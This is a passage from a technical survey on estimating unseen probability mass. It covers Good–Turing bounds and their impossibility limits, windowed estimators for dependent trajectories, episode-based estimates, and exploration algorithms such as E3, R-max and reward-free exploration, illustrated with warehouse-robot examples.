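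unseen mass ≤ estimate + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ.

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is the estimate plus 0.092.

McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, sharpened the bounds on how far the unseen mass can be from its average. It exceeds its average by more than ε with probability at most e^(−nε²), and falls short by more than ε with probability at most e^(−1.36nε²). Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass*, found a simpler proof and improved the constant from 1.36 to 1.92.

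Each draw lands on only one state, so the states' absences are negatively associated, and the unseen mass concentrates at least as well as if each state were missing independently of the others. The proof can therefore work with a sum of independent terms, though these are very unequal. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard tool for such sums, uses only the size of each term. A state of probability 0.5 therefore weakens the bound just as much after 10,000 draws as after ten, even though 10,000 draws are practically certain to include it. Berend and Kontorovich instead use an inequality that also accounts for the probability that the sample misses each state.

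With this inequality, a state of probability p contributes at most a constant times p/n to the bound. The probabilities add up to 1, so the total is at most that constant divided by n. This is why the interval does not depend on the number of states. Similarly, a state contributes at most p²(1 − p)^n to the variance of the unseen mass. This is never more than p/(en), so the variance is at most 1/(en).

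Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2013), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, combined the three differences into one interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the unseen mass lies between

estimate − 1/n − (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/n) and estimate + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/n).

For δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, ln(4/δ) is 4.38, the square root is 0.0209 and the margin is 0.051. For the robot, the interval runs from 0 to 0.056. If the engineers need only an upper limit, they can replace ln(4/δ) with ln(2/δ), which reduces the margin to 0.046 and the limit to 0.051, ten times the estimate. Reducing this margin to 0.001 would take about 21.5 million draws.

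At 95% confidence, a cruder argument gives a smaller margin than the interval of Bubeck and colleagues. By Chebyshev's inequality, the error exceeds t with probability at most the mean squared error divided by t². The worst-case mean squared error is 0.608/n, ignoring a remainder of order 1/n², which gives a margin of 0.035. But this margin grows quickly with the required confidence, reaching 0.25 at 99.9%, compared with 0.07 for their interval. The two methods give the same margin at about 98%.

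Some arguments depend on the lower end of the interval instead. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, apply the Good–Turing estimate to arbitrary facts in training data, such as what someone had for lunch. From it they derive a minimum rate at which a calibrated language model, one whose probabilities match actual frequencies, generates false statements of this kind. If the unseen mass were much smaller than the estimate, that minimum would be too high. For 10,000 facts, their 95% lower limit on the unseen mass is the estimate minus 0.041.

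All these results require independent draws, so they do not apply directly to successive steps of one trajectory.

### Narrower intervals when few states are rare

A margin that covers every distribution is wider than most distributions need. If only a few states are rare enough for the sample to miss them, the unseen mass cannot vary much. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, derived bounds of Bernstein type, in which the margin depends on a variance as well as on the sample size. The unseen mass exceeds its average by more than

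√(2vs) + s/n

with probability at most e^(−s), where v is twice the expected number of states that occur at least twice, divided by n².

The general bound e^(−nε²) corresponds to v = 1/(2n), which is 0.00005 for the robot. If the expected counts equal the observed ones, so that 200 states occur at least twice, v is 400/10,000², or 0.000004, less than a tenth of the general value. With s = ln 100, the margin for the unseen mass is 0.0065. A similar bound on the number of singletons adds 0.0046, and the two bounds together fail in at most 5% of samples. The upper limit on the unseen mass is then 0.016 instead of 0.051.

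The engineers do not know the expected counts, so this calculation is an illustration rather than a guarantee. Ben-Hamou and colleagues also give intervals that use only observed counts, assuming that the sample size follows a Poisson distribution.

Another weakness of the upper bound is that its variance factor includes common states that are almost certain to appear in the sample. A thousand more such states would widen the margin but barely affect the unseen mass. The bound on downward deviations avoids this problem because it counts only the states that occur exactly twice.

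### Why no estimator has a small relative error everywhere

Suppose the first state has probability 1 − 1/n² in one environment and 1 − 1/(100n²) in another. With n = 10,000, the other states have a total probability of one in a hundred million in the first environment and one in ten billion in the second. In both environments, at least 99.99% of samples of size n contain only the first state. Any estimator of the unseen probability gives the same answer for that sample, so it must be wrong by a factor of at least ten in one of the environments. Replacing the 100 in the second probability with a million raises this minimum error to a factor of a thousand. So at a given sample size, no estimator can be accurate to within a constant factor for every distribution.

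This example changes the distribution to suit the sample size. One might hope that some estimator has a relative error that shrinks to zero as the sample grows, provided that the distribution stays fixed. Mossel and Ohannessian proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no estimator does this for every distribution. Their proof constructs a distribution that defeats any given estimator:

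1. Start with states of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Split each state after the first into a pair, with a quarter of the probability for one member and three quarters for the other. Each pair can have its larger member first or second, which gives infinitely many possible distributions.
2. Take two distributions that differ in the order of the tenth pair, and draw 6,656 states. Suppose the sample contains every state up to the first member of the tenth pair and none after it. The unseen states are the second member of that pair and all later pairs. Their mass is 0.00085 if the second member is the larger one and 0.00061 if it is the smaller one.
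3. The estimator gives the same answer in both cases, and no number is within 16% of both values. Samples of this kind are common enough under both distributions that the estimator must be off by more than 16% with probability at least 1 in 10,000 for one of them.
4. Do this for each pair in turn, starting with the first and doubling the sample size each time. Always fix the order that defeats the estimator. Later choices do not undo earlier failures, so the result is a single distribution on which the estimator keeps failing, however large the sample becomes.

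The theorem holds even if the estimator uses the fact that the distribution belongs to this family. The construction shows that no estimator has a relative error that vanishes for every distribution. But the failure probability of 1 in 10,000 is small, and the values in step 2 differ only by a factor of 1.4, so the construction does not show that large relative errors are common in practice.

### Why heavy tails help

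If the states have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the expected number of singletons stays near 1.4 no matter how many draws there are. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore usually 0, 1/n, 2/n or 3/n, and its relative error cannot shrink as n grows. With a heavy-tailed distribution, the relative error can shrink because there are enough rare states for the number of singletons to keep growing.

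Suppose the state probabilities are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A sample of 10,000 draws contains about 69 singletons, and the formula of Rajaraman and colleagues gives a typical relative error of 15%. A million draws contain about 690 singletons, and the relative error falls to 5%, even though the unseen mass is ten times smaller.

Ben-Hamou and colleagues proved that the relative error of Good–Turing goes to zero as the sample grows, under two conditions. The expected number of singletons must grow without limit, and the expected number of states seen twice must stay within a constant multiple of the expected number of singletons. Power laws meet both conditions, and so do some distributions with lighter tails whose probabilities still fall more slowly than in the halving sequence.

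When the unseen mass is small, the typical relative error is roughly √(Φ₁ + 2Φ₂)/Φ₁, where Φ₁ is the number of states seen once and Φ₂ the number seen twice. The error depends on these counts rather than on the sample size n. For the robot it is √90/50, or 19%. With two states seen once and one seen twice, it would be 100%, even in a sample of a billion draws.

Under a strong assumption about the distribution, the relative error can vanish even without a heavy tail. Mossel and Ohannessian show this for distributions in which each state's probability is a fixed but unknown fraction of the one before. An estimator can learn that fraction from the sample and use it to calculate the unseen mass. This works because one number determines the whole distribution, whereas the split pairs require a separate choice at every scale.

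### Testing on fresh states

The engineers can also stop adding to the training record and draw m new independent states as a hold-out sample. The unseen mass is then a fixed number M, and each new draw is an unseen state with probability M, so the number of draws that are unseen states follows a binomial distribution.

If none of the m new states is unseen, the 95% upper limit on M is the value at which this result has a probability of 5%. Solving (1 − M)^m = 0.05 gives M ≈ −ln(0.05)/m, or about 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For m = 1,000, the limit is about 0.003. One unseen state among the m draws raises the limit to about 4.7/m, and two raise it to about 6.3/m.

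A hold-out sample gives a much tighter guaranteed upper limit than the Good–Turing interval when the unseen mass is small. Even if 10,000 training draws contain no singletons, the general Good–Turing limit is 0.046, which 65 hold-out draws with no unseen states can match. If the robot's engineers drew 10,000 fresh states and found 50 of them unseen, a binomial bound of McAllester and Schapire would give a limit of 0.0073, compared with 0.051 from the training sample alone.

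The Good–Turing estimate compares much better on typical error. In its error formula, the term g(1 − g)/n is the error of a hold-out sample of n fresh draws, and the term with Φ₂ is the error added by reusing the training data. For the robot, the estimate is as accurate as a hold-out sample of about 5,500 draws, and it needs no extra data.

Hold-out testing is the better choice if fresh draws are easy to get, as in a simulator, and the claim concerns a small probability. Showing that the unseen mass M is at most 0.001 takes 3,000 draws, none of which lands in an unseen state, and a bound of 0.000001 takes three million. A hold-out sample can also make the relative error small, because it can be much larger than the training sample. Estimating M to within about 20% takes enough draws to find about 25 unseen states.

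The engineers must fix m in advance and count every test. If M is 0.003, a test of 1,000 draws has a 5% chance of finding no unseen states, but the chance that at least one of five such tests finds none is 23%. They can add the hold-out states to the training record afterwards. The upper limit remains valid as long as the visitation distribution stays the same, because adding states cannot increase the unseen mass.

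When data are scarce, holding some out for testing leaves more states unseen in training and can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose a robot has 1,000 equally probable states and its engineers can collect only 1,000 draws. If they train on all of them, the unseen mass is about 0.37 and Good–Turing has a typical error of 0.025. If they hold out 200, the unseen mass after training is about 0.45 and the hold-out estimate has a typical error of 0.035. With only 20 draws, holding out five would give an upper limit of 0.45 on the unseen mass even if all five were familiar. If the agent has already trained on the only log that exists, the engineers have no fresh sample to test on and must rely on the Good–Turing estimate.

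## Estimating unseen mass from one long trajectory

An agent's log usually records consecutive steps. If we remove one step to calculate the Good–Turing estimate, the rest of the sample still includes the steps just before and after it, when the agent was probably in the same state or a nearby one.

### A process that mostly stays put

In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj illustrate the problem with a "sticky" process. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 1 − p and otherwise jumps to a state drawn from a fixed distribution. That distribution is also the process's long-run visitation distribution, so p affects only how quickly the process moves between states.

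With a million equally probable states, p = 0.01 and a trajectory of 10,000 steps, the process jumps about 100 times and visits about 101 states, which leaves an unseen mass of 0.9999. But a state can be a singleton only if the process jumps into it and then jumps out at the next step. Each jump has probability 0.01, so the expected Good–Turing estimate is about 0.0001, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the agent has seen nearly everything.

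A longer log does not help if the number of states is even larger. When p is at most 1/4, the estimate is off by at least 0.5 on average at any sample size, provided there are enough states.

The Good–Turing estimate can also be too high. Suppose a patrol robot visits 10,000 locations in a fixed order and has just finished its first lap. It has visited every location exactly once, so the estimate is 1, but the unseen mass is 0.

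Good–Turing nevertheless works well on text, where neighbouring words also depend on each other. Chandra, Thangaraj and Rajaraman (2021), in *How good is Good-Turing for Markov samples?*, looked for conditions that explain this. With independent draws, each draw multiplies the probability of having avoided a state of probability π by 1 − π. In a Markov chain, each step eventually multiplies it by some other factor λ. Their main condition is that λ is at most 1 − cπ for every state, with the same positive constant c. They built transition probabilities from five *New York Times* articles and three chapters of *Great Expectations*, and found that 1 − λ was roughly proportional to π. On sequences generated from these probabilities, Good–Turing's error fell as the sample grew.

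The sticky process also satisfies that condition, with c = p, but it violates one of their other conditions. Words seldom repeat immediately, but this process goes a long time without visiting a rare state and then visits it a hundred times in a row, so the state is almost never a singleton.

### Leaving out a window

The windowed Good–Turing estimator, or WingIt, removes an observation's neighbours along with it:

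1. Choose a window size τ.
2. For each observation, set aside that observation and the τ − 1 observations on either side.
3. Check whether its state occurs anywhere in the rest of the trajectory. If it does not, count the observation as new.
4. Divide the number of new observations by n.

With τ = 1, this is the ordinary Good–Turing estimate. In the twelve-step trajectory A A B B B C C A A D D D, no state appears exactly once, so Good–Turing gives 0. With τ = 3, each B, C and D counts as new because every other occurrence of its state is at most two steps away. The As do not count because the agent left A and came back more than two steps later, so the estimate is 8/12, or about 0.67. With τ = 2, the other occurrences must be at most one step away, so the first and last steps in B and D no longer count, and the estimate drops to 4/12.

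Searching the whole trajectory for every observation would take on the order of n² comparisons, but the algorithm in *Just Wing It* needs only two passes. The first pass records where each state occurs. In the second, observation i counts as new if its state first occurs after step i − τ and last occurs before step i + τ. The D at step 10 counts as new because D first occurs at step 10, which is after step 7, and last occurs at step 12, which is before step 13.

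The window has to be long enough that the state at its end depends little on the state at its start. The mixing time T is the number of steps after which, from any starting state, the probability of every set of states is within 1/4 of its long-run value. For the sticky process, the largest difference from the long-run probabilities after t steps is almost exactly (1 − p)^t, so with p = 0.01 the mixing time is 138 steps.

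An observation in the sticky process counts as new only if its stay extends fewer than τ steps both before and after it. Away from the ends of the log, the probability of this is about (1 − (1 − p)^τ)². The expected estimates for the 10,000-step log are as follows.

| Window τ | Expected estimate (true unseen mass 0.9999) |
|---|---|
| 1 (Good–Turing) | 0.0001 |
| 138 (the mixing time) | 0.57 |
| 427 | 0.97 |
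| 1,000 | 0.9998 |

A window equal to the mixing time is clearly too short. The theorem in *Just Wing It* requires a window after which the gap is at most T/n. Here that is 0.0138, which the process reaches after 427 steps. The mean squared error is then at most a constant times τ/n. For trajectories of at least 4T steps, a window of T × ln(n/T) is always long enough, so the error is of order

(T/n) × ln(n/T).

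The number of states does not appear in this bound. Apart from the logarithm, n dependent steps are worth about n/T independent draws, so the 10,000 steps of the sticky process are worth about 72 independent draws.

Part of the proof shows why leaving out so much data raises the unseen mass only slightly on average. The increase from leaving out one window is the probability of the states that occur only in that window. Windows centred 2τ steps apart do not overlap, so a state can be exclusive to at most one of them, and the increases add up to at most 1. There are n/(2τ) such windows, so the average increase is at most 2τ/n, or 0.085 for a window of 427 steps.

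*Just Wing It* restates an earlier lower bound of order T/n on the worst-case mean squared error of any estimator, which holds even if only sticky processes are considered. WingIt's rate is therefore the best possible up to a logarithmic factor. If the trajectory is shorter than the mixing time, the worst-case error of every estimator stays above a fixed constant. The patrol robot is an extreme case, because its position never becomes independent of where it started.

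The upper bound contains an unspecified constant, so engineers cannot turn the bound into a numerical margin like those for independent draws. If the constant were 1, the typical error for the sticky process could be as large as 0.21.

### Simulations and a Dickens novel

*Just Wing It* tests the estimator on sticky processes with 1.2n equally probable states. When the process had a 50% chance of staying in its current state, the error of Good–Turing did not shrink as n grew. A window of 4 still left a constant bias, but with a window of 8 the error fell steadily. The formula above explains the difference, since it gives expected estimates of 0.16 for τ = 1, 0.58 for τ = 4 and 0.65 for τ = 8, compared with a true unseen mass of about 0.66. Among powers of two, the best windows were 4, 16 and 64 for staying probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. On independent draws, where no window is necessary,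 larger windows increased the error only slightly. When the right window is uncertain, one that is too long is therefore safer than one that is too short.

The paper also proposes a way to choose the window from the data. The method splits the trajectory into thirds, ignores the middle third and calculates the share of the last third spent in states absent from the first. It then tries windows of 1, 2, 4 and so on within the first third, and picks the smallest window whose estimate is within √(3τ/n) of that share. This worked nearly as well as the best window in most simulations, but needed much longer trajectories when the process was very sticky. For our log of 10,000 steps, it would typically choose a window of 256, which gives an estimate of about 0.86 instead of 0.9999. The method has no proven guarantee, and the error theorem does not cover it because the theorem requires a window chosen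 independently of the data.

The paper tests the estimator on the text of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which has 136,092 words, 10,542 of them distinct. It treats the word frequencies in the whole novel as the true distribution and excerpts as trajectories. The unseen mass fell from about 0.45 for 600-word excerpts to about 0.1 for 19,200-word excerpts. Errors were similar for all window sizes, including τ = 1. The estimator therefore worked here on a sequence that is not a Markov chain, but an agent that lingers in one place is more like the sticky process than like a novel.

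### Hidden states and higher counts

If a robot acts on camera images, the sequence of images may not be a Markov chain, even if the sequence of the robot's true locations is. *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2025) extends WingIt to processes in which the dependence between past and future fades exponentially with the gap between them. These processes include some hidden Markov models, where each observation depends on an unobserved state.

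They also estimate the total probability of the states that occur exactly once, exactly twice and so on. For low counts, they use the share of observations whose state occurs that many times outside the window. For counts of about n^(1/3) or more, they use empirical frequencies. The error, defined as half the sum of the absolute errors over all counts, is at most of order √(τ ln n)/n^(1/6). This bound shrinks slowly, since halving n^(−1/6) takes 64 times as much data.

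Their result needs a longer window than the earlier theorem, and its guarantee is very weak on slow processes. For the sticky process with p = 0.01, √τ/n^(1/6) drops below 1 only after nearly three trillion steps, even ignoring the logarithm and the constant. One reason is that a high count no longer means that a state is common. After 10,000 steps, the estimator switches to empirical frequencies at a count of about 21, so a state that the process visited once, for 100 steps, gets a probability of 0.01 instead of one in a million.

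Nakul and colleagues give a more useful error bound for the unseen mass alone. Its main term is √(τ/n) multiplied by a factor that is smaller when the states that occur fewer than about 4τ times have less total probability. If those states have a total probability of 0.01, the main term is about a tenth of its worst-case size.

### Three assumptions that a learning agent can break

**A known mixing time.** The engineers need an upper bound on the mixing time to choose the window, but the log may not contain the evidence for one. Suppose that at each step the robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of straying into a loading yard. A log of 10,000 steps that starts elsewhere misses the yard 90% of the time. The yard accounts for 0.0001 of the robot's long-run visits if the robot leaves after ten steps on average, and 0.09 if it stays for 10,000 steps on average. Logs that miss the yard look the same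 in both cases, so any estimator gives the same answer for both, and the engineers cannot tell which case they are in. In the second case the mixing time is about 12,000 steps, longer than the log, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path*, prove that this difficulty is general. Even with two states, no method can reliably estimate how quickly a chain mixes from fewer than about 1/(4π) steps, where π is the probability of the rarer state. With many states, the trajectory may have to visit every state repeatedly before the estimate is reliable, and by then no states are unseen.

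Hsu and colleagues construct a confidence interval for the mixing time from the trajectory alone. It applies to reversible chains, which look statistically the same when run backward. Even our five-state warehouse robot's chain is not reversible, since the robot goes straight from the shelf to the dock but never straight from the dock to the shelf. *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (2024) gives intervals for a less strict measure of convergence, the average-mixing time, but these too are valid only for sufficiently long trajectories.

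The WingIt estimate assumes a fixed policy. A learning agent changes its policy, so its log has no single visitation distribution. Suppose it spends 5,000 steps exploring, with a new state at almost every step, and then 5,000 steps moving among ten familiar states. The WingIt estimate is about 0.5, although the next step is almost certain to be in a familiar state. If the two halves are reversed, the estimate is still about 0.5, but the next step is almost certain to be in a new state. Adding the agent's learned parameters to the state description would restore the Markov property, but the parameters keep changing, so no state would ever recur.

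The engineers can instead stop training and record a hold-out trajectory under the final policy. However, the rule of three does not apply to this trajectory because its steps are dependent. For example, a thousand steps of the sticky process contain only about ten jumps.

**Returning to earlier states.** Many games have levels that the player cannot re-enter. If an agent spends 200 steps in each of 50 one-way levels and the state is the level, the chance that the next step is in a new level is about 1 in 200. Good–Turing gives 0, and WingIt with a window of 200 gives 1. An agent also cannot return to earlier states if the state description includes a clock or a dwindling fuel supply. In such environments it makes more sense to ask what will happen the next time the agent starts from the beginning.

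### Counting episodes instead of steps

Many tasks consist of episodes that each begin with a reset. If the policy is fixed and every reset draws its starting state independently from the same distribution, whole episodes are independent draws, even if the steps within each one are strongly dependent. The leave-one-out argument then applies to episodes without a mixing time. The result below is derived from a general theorem and is not a published result about reinforcement learning.

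Suppose the engineers record m episodes. To estimate the probability that a new episode will contain at least one unseen state, they can count the episodes that contain a state found in no other episode and divide by m. If 30 of 1,000 episodes contain such a state, the estimate is 0.03. As with single draws, the estimate is exactly unbiased for a log of m − 1 episodes.

Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, bound the error of leave-one-out estimates for any kind of independent sample. In this case, the mean squared error is at most

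1/(2m) + 3s.

Here s is the probability that a new episode would meet an unseen state if the last recorded episode were deleted, but not otherwise. For this to happen, the new episode must contain a state that occurs in the last recorded episode and in no other recorded episode. Each state in the new episode can meet this condition for at most one recorded episode. If episodes contain ℓ distinct states on average, then on average there are at most ℓ recorded episodes whose individual deletion would make this difference. All m recorded episodes are equally likely to be among them, so s ≤ ℓ/m and the mean squared error is at most (3ℓ + 0.5)/m.

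For 1,000 episodes with 20 distinct states each, the typical error is at most 0.25. With 200 states each, the limit is 0.77, which is nearly useless. These are worst-case limits, and the error is often much smaller.

Long episodes can make the estimate vary more because one long episode can include states that would otherwise be unique to many other episodes. If each of 1,000 short episodes contains a state that occurs in no other, the estimate is 1. Replacing one of them with a long episode that visits every state leaves the other 999 with no unique states, and the estimate falls to 0.001 or less. When the data are independent draws of single states, replacing one draw changes the Good–Turing estimate by at most 2/n. If one episode in a thousand visits every state, about 37% of 1,000-episode logs contain no such episode and give an estimate near 1, while the others give an estimate near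 0.

In that example the true probability changes along with the estimate, because a log that includes a tour leaves nothing unseen. In other cases the estimate can be far from the true probability. Suppose two episodes each visit all but one of 1,000 rooms and miss different rooms. Each visits a room that the other misses, so the estimate is 1, but the true probability is 0 because together they have covered every room.

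The error limit does not grow with episode length if the engineers instead estimate the average share of a new episode's steps that the agent will spend in unseen states. They calculate the fraction of each recorded episode's steps spent in states that occur in no other episode, then average these fractions. Each step of a new episode can depend on at most one recorded episode for its state to count as seen, so the expected change in the unseen share from deleting an episode is at most 1/m, and the mean squared error is at most 3.5/m. For 1,000 episodes, the typical error is at most 0.06. Weighting the steps by the discount factor gives an estimate of the unseen mass under the discounted visitation distribution, with the same error limit.

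The agent can also estimate the number of new states per episode. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, study samples that each show many features, such as genomes with many variants. To estimate how many new features the next sample will show, they divide the number of features that occur in exactly one sample by the number of samples. If the 30 unusual episodes above contain 90 states that occur in only one episode, the agent should expect 0.09 new states per episode, although only 3% of episodes will contain any. The mean squared error is at most about 2W/m, where W is the average number of features per sample. Ayed and colleagues assume that features occur independently, but states in an episode do not, since the robot, for example, cannot reach the side corridor without passing through the aisle.

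Independent episodes also make hold-out testing simple, because the rule of three applies with fresh episodes in place of fresh draws as long as the policy stays fixed.

A single long trajectory sometimes splits into independent episodes. Under a fixed policy, what the warehouse robot does after returning to the dock does not depend on its earlier trips, so the engineers can cut its log at each return and treat every round trip as an episode. At an average of four steps per trip, 10,000 steps contain about 2,500 trips. The results describe trips rather than time, so a trip through the loading yard might be very rare and still take up a large share of the robot's operating time.

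## How the unseen mass depends on the policy and on exploration

The estimates so far describe the policy that produced the log. Under a different policy, the same log can leave far more probability unseen.

Suppose a robot starts every trip at a junction between a left and a right corridor. A trip has ten steps, one at the junction and nine in different cells of the chosen corridor. The engineers record 1,000 trips under a policy that always turns left. No state appears exactly once in the data, so the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass is 0, which is correct for this policy. But a policy that always turns right spends nine of its ten steps in unseen states, so its unseen mass is 0.9. Both numbers would stay the same if the engineers recorded more trips to the left.

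Occasional right turns help only if the log contains one. If the policy turns right on 1% of trips, a log of 100 trips has a 37% chance of containing no right turns. In that case, the unseen mass is 0.009 for this policy but still 0.9 for the policy that always turns right, because that policy visits the cells in the right corridor 100 times as often (a density ratio of 100).

A learning agent, unlike a statistician with a fixed sample, can respond by choosing a policy that goes where its data are missing.

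### Seen once is not yet known

A single visit removes a state from the unseen mass but teaches the agent little about it. When the warehouse robot first drives from the aisle toward the shelf, it either arrives or ends up in the side corridor, so from that one try it would estimate the risk of a blocked path at 0% or 100%. The true risk is 5%, and estimating it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 1,800 tries.

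Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, therefore separate states that the agent has never visited, states that it has visited too rarely, and known states. A state is known once the agent has tried every action in it often enough to predict the rewards and next states accurately. Their proof uses a threshold of order (NTG/ε)⁴ tries per action, where N is the number of states, T the number of steps the agent plans ahead, G the largest possible return and ε the tolerated shortfall. For five states, T = 10, G = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 500⁴, or about 60 billion. Kearns and Singh did not seriously try to reduce the threshold, and their argument works with any threshold that makes the predictions accurate enough.

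### Explore or exploit

Their algorithm, E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), plans with a simplified model. The model keeps the known states unchanged and merges all others into one "outside" state, which gives no reward and which the agent can never leave.

The explore-or-exploit lemma concerns the next T steps from any known state. For any α between 0 and 1, at least one of these statements is true:

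- Some policy earns, in the simplified model, within α of the best T-step return possible in the real environment.
- Some policy reaches the outside within T steps with probability at least α/G.

The proof assumes that rewards are never negative and has four steps:

1. Take the policy with the best T-step return in the real environment. Divide its possible paths into those that stay among known states and those that leave.
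2. The paths that stay have the same probabilities and rewards in the simplified model. Their contribution to the return is therefore at most what the policy earns in that model.
3. If no policy in the model comes within α of the best return, the paths that stay fall short of it by more than α. The paths that leave must contribute the difference.
4. No path earns more than G, so the paths that leave have a total probability of at least α/G.

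For example, let the return be the average reward per step, with a maximum of 1. If the robot can earn at most 0.3 among known states but 0.5 in the whole warehouse, paths that leave the known states contribute at least 0.2, so the best policy reaches an unknown state on at least 20% of its paths.

The robot does not know that 0.5 is possible. But it can plan in the simplified model with a reward only for reaching the outside, which gives the highest probability of getting there under any policy. If this probability is below α/G, the lemma guarantees that the best policy in the model is within α of the optimum, even if many states remain unseen.

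The same calculation bounds the unseen mass for every policy at once. If no policy has more than a 1% chance of reaching the outside within T steps, then even a policy the robot has never tried meets an unseen state on at most 1% of T-step runs from the same starting state. However, the calculation relies on estimated transitions. If a door opens once in a million tries, the robot will probably not see it open in a few thousand, and the model will treat it as a wall. The proof allows for such errors by showing that very rare transitions have little effect within T steps.

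In the version that does not need to know the best possible return, E3 works as follows:

1. In an unknown state, take the action that the agent has tried least often there.
2. When every action has reached the threshold, mark the state as known.
3. In a known state, find the policy most likely to reach the outside within T steps. If its probability is above ε/(2G), follow it.
4. Otherwise, follow the policy with the highest return in the simplified model.

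Exploration must end because the number of states is finite. With five states and a threshold of 1,000 visits per state, the agent spends at most 5,000 steps in unknown states. If ε = 0.1 and G = 1, each attempt to explore succeeds with probability at least 0.05, so 100,000 attempts are enough on average. Random actions can be much slower. Suppose a corridor has 20 cells, and in each cell one of two actions moves the agent forward while the other returns it to the start. An agent that chooses at random takes about two million steps to reach the end.

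With discounted rewards, E3 guarantees a near-optimal policy only from the state in which the agent stops exploring. If the robot has driven through a one-way door, its policy is guaranteed to be near-optimal only relative to the best policy from the far side, even if the robot could have earned much more by staying.

### Treating the unknown as rewarding

R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) needs no separate exploration policy. Its model initially assumes that every action in every state earns the maximum reward, and the agent always follows the best policy in that model.

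*Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) analyses a version that counts how many times each action has been tried in each state. Until an action has been tried m times in that state, the model values it at 1/(1 − γ), the value of receiving a reward of 1 at every step forever. After that, the model uses the observed rewards and transitions.

With γ = 0.9, an untried action is worth 10. Suppose the robot can earn 0.5 per step among known states, which is worth 5, and an untried action is k steps away with no reward on the way. The trip is worth 10 × 0.9^k, or 5.3 for six steps and 4.8 for seven. The robot therefore makes the six-step trip but not the seven-step one. It loses nothing by skipping the longer trip, which would be worth less than staying among known states even if the action led to the maximum reward.

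R-max gets the same result as the explore-or-exploit lemma because its model never underestimates the value of the best policy, apart from small estimation errors. If the agent's policy rarely leads to insufficiently tried actions, it earns nearly what the model predicts and is therefore near-optimal; otherwise, the agent soon collects the missing data.

Strehl and colleagues proved that the agent's policy is more than ε below the optimum on at most about S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For the five-state warehouse robot with four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this is 100 million steps. The bound covers the worst case, and the actual number can be far smaller in practice. The poor steps can also occur at any time, so a robot that first enters a rare corridor after years of good work may do badly then.

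E3 and R-max rely on repeated visits to the same state. When almost every observation is new, agents can use exploration bonuses from learned models instead.

### States that no policy is likely to reach

Some states are so hard to reach that no policy can visit them often enough to learn about them in a reasonable time. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) excludes these states by defining which states are significant. In a task with episodes of H steps, a state is δ-significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. In the paper's example, the best action for reaching one state succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶, and another state is impossible to reach. Neither is significant for δ = 10⁻⁵.

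The total probability of the insignificant states has a limit that holds for every policy. At any given step, a policy reaches each of them with probability below δ. There are at most S of them, so their total probability at that step is at most δS. Adding up the H steps gives

probability of meeting any insignificant state in an episode ≤ δ × S × H.

For δ = 10⁻⁶, 1,000 states and 100 steps, the limit is 0.1 per episode. The expected share of steps in such states is at most δS, or 0.001.

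The true probability can be much lower than the limit. If each of the 1,000 states requires a different first action, a policy that picks one action has almost no chance of reaching the other 999. The limit is nearly exact if the same action can lead to all of them.

A limit of 0.1 may still be too high for an agent that needs to find good policies. If each step earns at most 1, a visit to an insignificant state can change the return by up to H. These states can therefore change the expected return by up to δSH², which is 10 out of a possible 100 in this example. Jin and colleagues set δ to ε/(2SH²) to limit this change to ε/2. For ε = 1, δ is 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the probability of meeting an insignificant state falls to at most 0.005 per episode.

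### Exploring before the reward is known

In reward-free exploration, the agent first collects data without any rewards and must then find a near-optimal policy for whatever reward function it receives. Jin and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. For each state and step, pretend that being there at that step earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Run a standard learning algorithm to find policies that get there.
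2. Pick one of all these policies at random for each new episode, and record what happens.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities from these records.
4. When a reward function arrives, use the estimates to plan for it.

For the warehouse robot with 20-step episodes, the first step requires solving 100 separate learning problems. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) replaces them with a single run. The artificial reward for taking an action in a given state at a given step is 1/(c + number of earlier visits), where c is a constant, so it shrinks with each visit.

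The single run approximates a policy that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the visitation probabilities. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (Gu, Mitra and Javidi, 2026) brings this goal together with other possible goals for exploration. Suppose turning left always leads to room A, while turning right leads to room B 90% of the time and room C 10% of the time. To maximise the sum of logarithms over the three rooms, the robot should turn left on a third of its trips. To visit the least-visited room as often as possible, it should turn left on about 9% of them, which gives A and C equal shares.

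Under the logarithmic goal, if any other policy's probability of visiting each room is divided by the exploring policy's, the ratios add up to at most the number of rooms. Otherwise, a small move toward the other policy would increase the sum of logarithms. The exploring policy therefore cannot neglect a room that another policy visits often. In this example, the ratios add up to exactly 3 for both the policy that always turns left and the one that always turns right.

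The amount of data needed for reward-free exploration has fallen sharply since 2020. The following table omits constants, logarithms and the permitted failure probability. The last column is for the five-state robot with four actions, 20-step episodes and ε = 0.1.

| Method | Episodes | Five-state robot |
|---|---|---|
| R-max with a reward only for unknown states | H¹¹S²A/ε³ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
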